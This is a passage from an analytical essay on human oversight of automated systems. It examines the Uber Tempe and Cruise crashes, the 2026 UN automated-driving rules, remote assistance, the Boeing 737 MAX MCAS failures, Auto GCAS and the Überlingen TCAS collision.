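Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, share many of Green's doubts but argue that the value of human involvement depends on its design. They use the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation, a program that can pause to ask an outside source a question, in this case a person. They count a question as "real" only if the person's answer can change the result, and being able to stop the program does not count.

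This gives three kinds of design. In *trivial monitoring*, the person can stop the program but not otherwise change what it does. In *endpoint action*, the program does its work and then asks one real question, whose answer is the final result. In *involved interaction*, the program asks more than one real question, and the number may not be limited in advance. A route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or ask a series of questions about the trip and adjust its suggestions after each answer.

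Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential to make a system safe and reliable, because the person has more chances to notice errors and apply their judgement. But it takes the most time, and the relay does not leave enough time for even one question. The classification does not account for this. Twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to a single choice among $2^{20}$ (about a million) options, but Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that no person could manage that choice. "Trivial" is also a misleading word for safety purposes, because a worker doing only trivial monitoring can save a life by stopping a machine before it crushes someone.

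Their list of failures is more useful to a regulator. It covers faults in the AI, the workflow, the interface between person and machine, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Several of these combined in the fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019. The alarm system, which did not use AI, detected the fire but did not show the employee on duty exactly where it was. The employee was unsupervised and on the third day of the job. In France, fire alarms do not call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so a guard had to check the attic first. The guard climbed for about six minutes, but to the attic of the wrong building. The employee then rang a manager, who did not answer at first. No one called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the alarm.

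Human control was feasible at Notre-Dame because half an hour was plenty of time to make a phone call. It would have worked with a more precise alarm and better training, or with an automatic call to the fire brigade, though automatic calls would have led to some false callouts.

Blaming the person is often easier. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground past AI scanners and the staff who searched people the scanners flagged. Early suspicion fell on the staff. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have left them tired and distrustful of the scanners. They cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

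They also argue that designers face a trade-off. If a person makes one final decision, it is easy to say who made it, even if the machine left them little choice. If the person and the machine exchange fifty messages, the person may have more influence, but it is harder to tell who caused the result. A clear record that an operator approved an action is therefore weak evidence that the operator controlled it.

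An employer might reply that some operators neglect their work and would have less reason to pay attention if they were freed from all blame. That is a fair objection when the operator had the time and means to prevent the harm, but it would be unfair to blame a controller for failing to act within 80 milliseconds. The AI Act partly protects overseers, because its fines for breaking the high-risk rules apply to providers and deployers, at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But other laws determine who pays compensation or faces prosecution after an accident. If legislators allow a machine to act without human control, they should make clear in those laws that its operator is not to blame for failing to stop it.

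## Driverless cars: from the safety driver to the 2026 UN rules

The question of blame became urgent for companies developing driverless cars on 18 March 2018, when an automated test car killed a pedestrian for the first time. The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, struck Elaine Herzberg at night as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed a safety driver to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system went wrong.

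Companies describe such systems with a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4 the car needs no driver within its operational design domain. Uber was trying to build a Level 4 car, but during testing the safety driver had to watch the road as a Level 2 driver would.

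### The last six seconds in Tempe

In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 71 km/h (44 mph).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The software changes the class to "other" and treats her as stationary. |
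| 4.2 | The class changes back to "vehicle". |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | The class alternates between "vehicle" and "other". The software predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane. |
| 2.6 | The class changes to "bicycle". |
| 1.5 | The class is "other" again. She is now partly in the car's path, and the software plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | The class is "bicycle", fully in the car's path. Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins. |
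| 0.2 | The delay ends. The car starts to slow down and sounds an alert. |
| 0.02 | The safety driver takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 63 km/h. |

The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could not use several seconds of data showing her steadily crossing the road.

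There was enough time to stop. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the time left to start braking after the first detection was

$$5.6 - \frac{19.8}{2 \times 7} \approx 4.2 \text{ seconds}$$

Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate hard braking would have reduced the collision speed to about 28 km/h, which most pedestrians survive.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the system raised false alarms, and braking hard for no reason can cause a crash. They relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed the car gradually and alerted the driver. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and Volvo's braking system prevented the collision in 17.

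The safety driver had been streaming a television show on a phone. They looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's distraction. It also criticised Uber for poorly assessing risks and supervising its drivers, and for doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

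Madeleine Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, explains this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by shifting blame onto the operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of her main examples is Three Mile Island, where much of the early blame fell on operators whose control panel had misled them.

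The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly, because the safety driver could have prevented the death but was watching television. But the idea still explains what a verdict against the driver leaves out, since punishing the driver corrects none of Uber's decisions. Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier that people are poor at watching a machine that rarely needs them. Uber put one person alone in a car that usually drove well, rarely checked whether that person was watching, and relied on them to respond in an emergency.

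### How long a driver needs to take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). On average, drivers took a little under three seconds to respond to a warning or hazard, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 seconds to almost 20. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or looking at a screen, and faster when the situation was urgent. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton without any urgency, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

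If the Uber car had sounded its alert when it first detected Herzberg, an average driver would have had more than a second to spare, but the slower drivers would still have hit her. In the NRC's terms, taking over would have been feasible but not reliable. These studies mostly measure a driver's first response, but a driver who has touched the brake may not yet understand the situation.

Under Regulation No. 157, the UN's existing rule on automated lane keeping, a Level 3 car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds for a response before it starts a fallback. At 130 km/h the car travels about 360 metres in that time, and it has to deal with anything that happens on the way. The driver is therefore a useful backup for events the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

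In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter rules for handovers, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules. The driver would have to be physically positioned to use the controls, but would count as paying attention when looking at any of several relevant areas instead of just one. The car would give up control gradually and could take it back if the driver was not driving safely. If too little time remained for a handover, the car would have to go to a minimum risk state instead. These changes are sensible, because a driver about to take over should be checking the mirrors as well as the road ahead.

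The same group wants the rules to state clearly that the car must respond when its user asks to switch the system off. Yet Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives disabling the manual controls as an example of a safeguard against misuse. A passenger alarmed by a swerve may grab the wheel and steer back towards the cyclist the car was avoiding. But a passenger who sees the car is about to enter floodwater needs a way to stop it. A button that makes the car stop safely would allow this without letting passengers steer.

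Engineering standards also have to change when nobody is driving. ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic faults in cars, rates a hazard partly by its "controllability", meaning how likely the driver is to prevent harm by reacting in time. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes instead judging a driverless car by its fallback capability and by how well people outside the car can anticipate what it will do. Fallback capability is a natural replacement for the driver's reaction, but relying on people outside the car needs more caution, because a company could use it to shift part of the burden of preventing harm to pedestrians, including small children.

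### What the UN forum adopted

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving at Level 3 and above. Because countries approve cars in different ways, the rules come in two versions with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries such as the United States and Canada, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This second version is not binding in a country until that country writes it into national law.

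No. 185 is not yet in force in December 2026, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it should enter into force at the end of January 2027.

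The rules do not require anyone to have operational control of a Level 4 car. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to such cars, including ones with no steering wheel or pedals. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) summarises the several kinds of evidence that the rules require in place of a driver. The manufacturer must run an audited *safety management system*, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life. It must also submit a safety case, like the one for the mine truck, that includes results from simulation, test tracks and public roads.

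After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must promptly report critical events, such as collisions, and submit safety data every year. The framework assumes that a car's software does not learn while it drives, so the system on the road is the one the authority assessed. Each car must also support *remote termination*, which disables the driving system until an authorized person restores it. People can use this to withdraw a dangerous fleet, but it is too slow to stop a car that is about to hit a pedestrian.

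GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's co-chair told the forum the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Fixed tests would have been easier to enforce, but manufacturers could have designed their cars to pass them, and no list of tests would include everything that happens on a road. The rules have the same weakness as McDermid's proposal, because both depend on someone being able to judge the safety argument.

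That is a particular problem in the United States, where cars can be sold without a regulator's approval. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA, the US road safety agency, that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent assessment. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 2027, but it has not proposed binding rules based on No. 26.

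Every car must also record safety-relevant data. A June amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. In Tempe, such records would have shown the whole sequence from first detection to braking. The images may explain less about newer cars with "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has pointed out that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident involving such a system. The NTSB could see that Uber's software had changed its label from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", but an end-to-end model may not produce such labels.

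### As safe as a competent and careful driver

Under both versions of the UN rules, a car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or texting, but it does not specify a number. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the proposed guidance lets manufacturers explain how they apply the standard and favors no particular method. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) calls it an important research topic to work out which collisions such a driver could prevent, so the rules depend partly on an unanswered question.

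One possible answer is the model driver in Regulation No. 157, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². If a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the model driver covers 16 metres before braking and hits the child at about 27 km/h. If a computer reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes just as hard, the car stops 8 metres short of the child.

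If an authority used only this model, it could approve a car that hit the child, because the model driver would have hit the child too. The standard would be too lenient in the emergencies where a machine's fast reactions are most useful. A better reading gives more weight to "careful". A careful driver who saw parked cars and a playground might already have slowed to 40 km/h, and would then have stopped in about 21 metres. An authority should therefore assess how the car drives before a hazard appears as well as how fast it reacts, and should expect it to use its faster reactions.

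Consumer Reports wants objective criteria that let NHTSA check compliance. The argument for flexibility is that conditions differ between countries and any single formula will miss something. But without some common tests, two authorities could reach opposite conclusions about the same car, and under No. 185 the more lenient approval would be valid in the other participating countries.

### When pulling over causes the harm

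When a Level 4 car cannot continue, it has to reach a minimum risk state by itself. The UN rules call this a *mitigated risk condition*, and EU law calls it a *minimal risk condition*. Both terms are more accurate than "safe state", because the best available place to stop may still be dangerous.

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it moved off again with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

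Engineers who analysed the crash for Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The fallback worked as designed, but it relied on a wrong assessment of what had happened. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash. A good default is for the car to stay still after any collision with a person or an unidentified object until sensors or someone at the scene can confirm that nobody is under or against it.

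Braking is not always safe when a remotely driven car loses its connection. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) warns that if a human driver is following, braking carries a high probability of a rear-end collision, even when the car brakes no harder than a person would. It recommends installing a separate system that can bring the car to a lower-risk stop.

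The UN rules specify when a car must go to a minimum risk state but mostly leave the manufacturer to decide how it gets there and where it stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Under the proposed guidance, the car should stop fully and apply its parking brake. It could stop in its lane or on the hard shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space. China's mandatory standard, which will apply to new types of car from July 2027, is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during a fallback and should aim for the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

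Manufacturers can reasonably want this freedom, since the best place to stop depends on what has failed. Regulators could grant it more easily if they learned about every bad stop. But SAE argued in an April 2026 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the UN rules do not require a report when a car stops in an unsafe place or conflicts with other traffic on the way there. A collision like Cruise's would still have to be reported, but a stop just beyond a blind bend might not be if every driver happened to miss the car.

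The Cruise case also shows why regulators need the recordings themselves. The company's first written report to NHTSA did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and the agency later fined it $1.5 million. Seven seconds of images after an impact would make such an omission harder if the car started moving again within that time.

### What remote assistants can do

A person in a control centre often helps a stopped car move again. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons why a car might go to a minimum risk state, from flash ice and power failure to the behaviour of its passengers. They found that regulations and standards mostly don't cover what happens after the car stops. EU law allows the car to leave the minimum risk state only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause has gone, but has no rules for what to do if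 the cause remains.

The operator must work out what happened from whatever the car can transmit, decide whether moving is more dangerous than staying, and perhaps approve a route back into traffic. The operator may have had little to do for hours beforehand, and other cars may need help too. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes "rather likely", at least until operators gain experience. They think better technology could eventually replace some of this help, but expect early cars to need it.

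Countries differ in how much they let the remote operator do. In Germany, the operator can propose a different manoeuvre if the car requests one. In Switzerland, if the car cannot get going by itself, only a driver at the scene may move it. Suppose a car stranded in a traffic lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance each minute of being hit. The total risk is about 1 in 2,000 if a remote operator clears the lane in 5 minutes, and about 1 in 250 if a driver takes 40 minutes to arrive. The Swiss rule is safer only if remote operators make enough serious mistakes to outweigh the risk of the longer wait.

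A remote assistant is too slow to help in most emergencies while the car is moving. With half a second of delay in the video link and a typical takeover time of 2.7 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 44 metres before the assistant responds. The usual arrangement therefore leaves all the driving to the car. For example, a car stopped behind a parked van might send a request to cross the centre line, and the assistant answers while the car keeps monitoring oncoming traffic. *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, describes the assistant's role this way.

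The UN rules are much less clear. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* points out that the draft that became No. 185 used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination. The draft mentioned both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and negotiators could not agree on what either meant. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later proposal was to explain that the two terms mean the same thing and cover cases where the car needs help with "tactical functions" but still performs the entire driving task.

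This explanation contradicts itself. The UN's definition of the driving task includes tactical functions, such as deciding when to overtake. If a car needs a person's help with those, it is hard to see how the car performs the entire task. The dispute affects what the manufacturer has to prove. If the assistant only gives advice, the manufacturer must show that the car can recognise and reject bad advice. If the assistant makes part of the driving decision, the manufacturer must show that assistants decide correctly, in time and over an unreliable connection.

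In October the UK proposed separating four activities: remote termination, fleet management, assistance and remote driving. It also suggested possible new requirements for what a car should do when expected help does not come. These requirements should be a priority, because many cars can need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars encountered dark traffic lights across the city. The cars could treat these as four-way stops, but some sent requests for a person to confirm this. Waymo said that the surge of requests caused delays and added to congestion.

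Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour to human assistants, and each answer takes 30 seconds. About eight assistants will be busy at any time. If a power cut makes each car send a question every two minutes, the company needs 250 assistants. It cannot find that many at short notice, so the cars must be able to handle the situation without an answer and without all stopping in the road.

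There is also disagreement about what to report. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* describes a proposal to remove one item from a list of reportable failures, namely departures from the remote help set out in the safety case, on the grounds that the relevant part of the rules contains no such requirement. That may be the correct legal reading, but a regulator would want to know before a crash if a company had promised answers within 10 seconds and its staff usually took 60. Consumer Reports has asked for crash reports to state whether anyone was assisting or operating the car remotely.

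### How the EU and the UK define a driverless car

The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), last amended in March 2026. The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle laws like this one. The regulation provides for a "remote intervention operator", a term that the French transport directorate DGITM (2024) compares with France's own rules. This operator may not drive the car from a distance, which includes steering or braking it.

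The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has a clearer test, under which a vehicle is travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The British Standards Institution uses the same idea in its vocabulary of automated driving (BSI, 2023). Someone who watches the road from a distance, ready for an immediate safety-critical intervention, is by its definition driving remotely, even if they never touch a control.

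Under this test, a car that needs someone ready to save it does not legally count as driving itself and cannot be approved as self-driving. A company whose car passes cannot list a watchful human as a safeguard against sudden hazards. Uber's test car would have failed because its emergency response depended on the person at the wheel.

The Act also deals with the moral crumple zone. An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how an approved car drives. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance and must take over when the car issues a valid request. If they do not, the car must still be able to deal with the situation safely.

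The Act's safety standard is similar to the UN's, but approved cars must also make British roads safer overall. The government has said it aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

Drivers still have to know which kind of car they are in. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, the driver remains responsible even when the car steers and changes speed. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) warns in its *Briefing* that such a car can look almost identical to one whose driver is not responsible while it drives itself. A driver who confuses the two may look away at the wrong time, as the safety driver did in Tempe. The UK Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to cause this confusion.

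### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

A company could try to avoid arguments about model drivers by simply showing that its cars kill fewer people. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. They used the US rate for 2013 of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate $r$ per mile as human drivers, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $(1-r)^n$. For 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

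$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A company with a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to show that its cars were probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate their death rate to within 20%, it would need to drive them about 8.8 billion miles.

In 2016 these totals seemed out of reach. Waymo, the largest US operator, has since reported 96 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2025 and 127 million by the end of September. At that pace, it would pass 275 million around the end of 2026.

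But the figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo and was then fatally struck by another car. Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include these two. Including them raises the distance the fleet needs to about 580 million miles.

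Crashes that are less severe than fatal ones are more common, so researchers can compare their rates sooner. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars prevent injuries where they operate. It is weaker evidence about deaths, many of which happen on fast rural roads, and we can infer little from it about other companies' cars.

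The software also changes while the miles accumulate. According to a paper on AI in vehicles summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, retraining a car's model creates a new version that engineers must validate again. If an update changes how the car recognises pedestrians, 100 million miles with the old version may not show that the new one is safe. This is one reason to require a safety case as well as a driving record, since the company can use the safety case to explain which earlier evidence still applies. It is also a reason for companies to report the miles their systems drive, as Consumer Reports has requested, because a crash count means little without the mileage.

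Near misses could reveal a problem sooner. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of warning measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better of the two measures it reported, distance to the vehicle in front, would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is useful for deciding which fleets to inspect, but most alarms would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes. The records come from human drivers, so someone will have to check whether following too closely predicts crashes equally well when a computer is driving.

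## Aircraft: automatic systems and the pilot's power to override

Manufacturers can build a driverless car without a steering wheel, but an airliner still carries two pilots, whose job includes taking over when automatic systems fail. How well this protects passengers depends on how the designers divided authority between the pilots and the automatic systems. Pilots could override an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, but 346 people died in two crashes after it malfunctioned. Some fighter jets take control from a pilot who is about to hit the ground. When two airliners are about to collide, the pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

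### The override on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. If the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by changing the angle of the *stabiliser*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

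A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger MCAS, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Pilots could stop or reverse the resulting nose-down movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS acted again if the reading was still too high five seconds later. A sensor stuck at a false high reading could therefore cause repeated nose-down commands, each of which the pilots had to undo.

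On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, a warning of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this and later extended the flaps for almost two minutes. When they retracted the flaps again, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few commands, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

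If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time it activates and the pilots reverse only 2 degrees, the shortfalls add up to 3 degrees after six activations.

The override had worked on the aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew faced the same fault and landed safely. Their captain noticed the stabiliser moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he disconnected it for the rest of the flight.

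Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board, although the crew had apparently used the cutout switches that turn off the stabiliser's electric motor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already told 737 MAX pilots to use these switches if the stabiliser pushed the nose down without their command, and to leave the motor off. The crew discussed the switches after the second automatic nose-down command. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The switches had also disconnected the pilots' own electric trim, leaving them with a hand wheel that is hard to turn at high speed. The flight data suggest that they turned the motor back on about half a minute before impact and briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later the automatic system, MCAS, pushed it down again.

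The switches could stop MCAS but could not reverse the trim it had already applied, and they disabled the pilots' quickest way to reverse it. An inspector who checked only that the aircraft had an off switch would have missed these problems.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted MCAS command and take "immediate action", which the NTSB's report does not define in seconds. In 2020, the congressional committee that investigated the crashes reported that US guidance assumed a response within four seconds, and that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

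The assumption also affected how much engineering the system needed. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct the fault, it classified an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, a major failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than once in a billion. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours meets the catastrophic limit only if pilots fail to correct it no more than once in 10,000 times. Three crews faced the fault on ordinary flights, and two crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would fail, but if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 1 in 33 million.

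Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not have to deal with a shaking column or conflicting speed and altitude readings. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design Says NTSB* (2019), Robert Sumwalt, then NTSB chairman, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what these crews experienced. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a fault could trigger, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots.

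Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. The NTSB was therefore also concerned about other aircraft, including some designed abroad to similar standards.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from the two sensors and does not activate if they differ by too much. According to Air101 (2019), the FAA's Daniel Elwell said the redesigned MCAS could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Boeing also limited the system's power so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column, and pilots now train for the fault in a simulator. These changes still rely on the pilots but require much less of them.

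### Auto GCAS and the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects fighter pilots who are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Pilots can pass out in tight turns because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The system combines GPS with a digital map of the terrain, according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. It continuously calculates the path the jet would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up hard. When that path would only just clear the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

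Take a jet that is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, 1,000 metres above flat ground. It loses 125 metres of height a second, so it will hit the ground in 8 seconds. If it needs one second to roll upright and then pulls up with a net acceleration $a$ of 40 m/s², it needs a height of

$$h = vt\sin\theta + \frac{v^2}{a}(1-\cos\theta) \approx 125 + 210 = 335 \text{ metres}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the rolling time and $\theta$ the angle of the dive. With a safety margin of 50 metres, Auto GCAS can wait almost 5 seconds before it acts. A warning for a pilot who needs 3 seconds to respond would have to come after only 2. Pilots who attack ground targets dive like this on purpose, and they would hear false warnings all the time.

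The designers ranked three goals: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. They put avoiding collisions last because a jet that pulled up unexpectedly could hit another aircraft in its formation, and pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. They therefore accepted that the system would fail to prevent some collisions. For instance, it should do nothing if its position data are doubtful.

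Auto GCAS activates without any action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, Defence Blog reports. The override does little harm because an unconscious pilot cannot misuse it, and an alert pilot may need it if the map is wrong. A disoriented pilot could still cancel a correct recovery, but would have little time to do so once the system acts.

In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during training, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and saved the pilot's life (*Fruits of Labor*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported a similar rescue as the fourth confirmed save. Lockheed Martin later put the total saved at 10 pilots and nine F-16s. The true number is likely to be higher, because that count is probably several years old and the F-35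 has also had the system since 2019.

The saves are strong evidence that the system works when pilots need it, since an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died without it. But a count of saves leaves out recoveries that came too late and unnecessary pull-ups, and a regulator would want to know how often each happened.

When a pilot becomes incapacitated at high altitude, an automatic system has more time to act, but it must also land the aircraft. Garmin's Emergency Autoland does this for some small aircraft. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes the system's first use in a real emergency, when a twin turboprop lost cabin pressure and the system landed it near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks, were conscious and had operational control, but they sensibly let the system finish the flight because they faced cloud,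 mountains and ice. In the NRC's terms, one landing shows that the system is feasible but does not show that it is reliable.

### When the controller and the machine disagree

Airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It detects other aircraft by radio and, if two are likely to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

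On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying more than 40 schoolchildren and a DHL cargo aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. The lone Swiss controller on duty noticed the danger late and, according to Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, gave instructions only 43 seconds before the collision. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, but TCAS instructed them to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

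The Tupolev's crew had no clear rule to follow. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, German investigators found that one manual forbade pilots to manoeuvre against TCAS, while a TCAS guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control. International rules did not settle the matter either. In Japan 17 months earlier, a controller's instructions had conflicted with TCAS, and two airliners with 677 people on board had missed each other by 35 feet, according to Albright's (2012) *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

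The aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if the Tupolev had descended as the controller instructed and the DHL aircraft had stayed level. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Pilots therefore need a rule about which to obey, even if the two are equally reliable.

Giving TCAS priority made sense because it coordinates both aircraft directly, whereas a controller may not know which instructions the system has given. According to FlightGlobal, the German investigators concluded that pilots must always follow TCAS, even against a controller's instruction. Checking with the controller first could use up the time left to avoid the other aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then changed its rules to require pilots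 to follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller.

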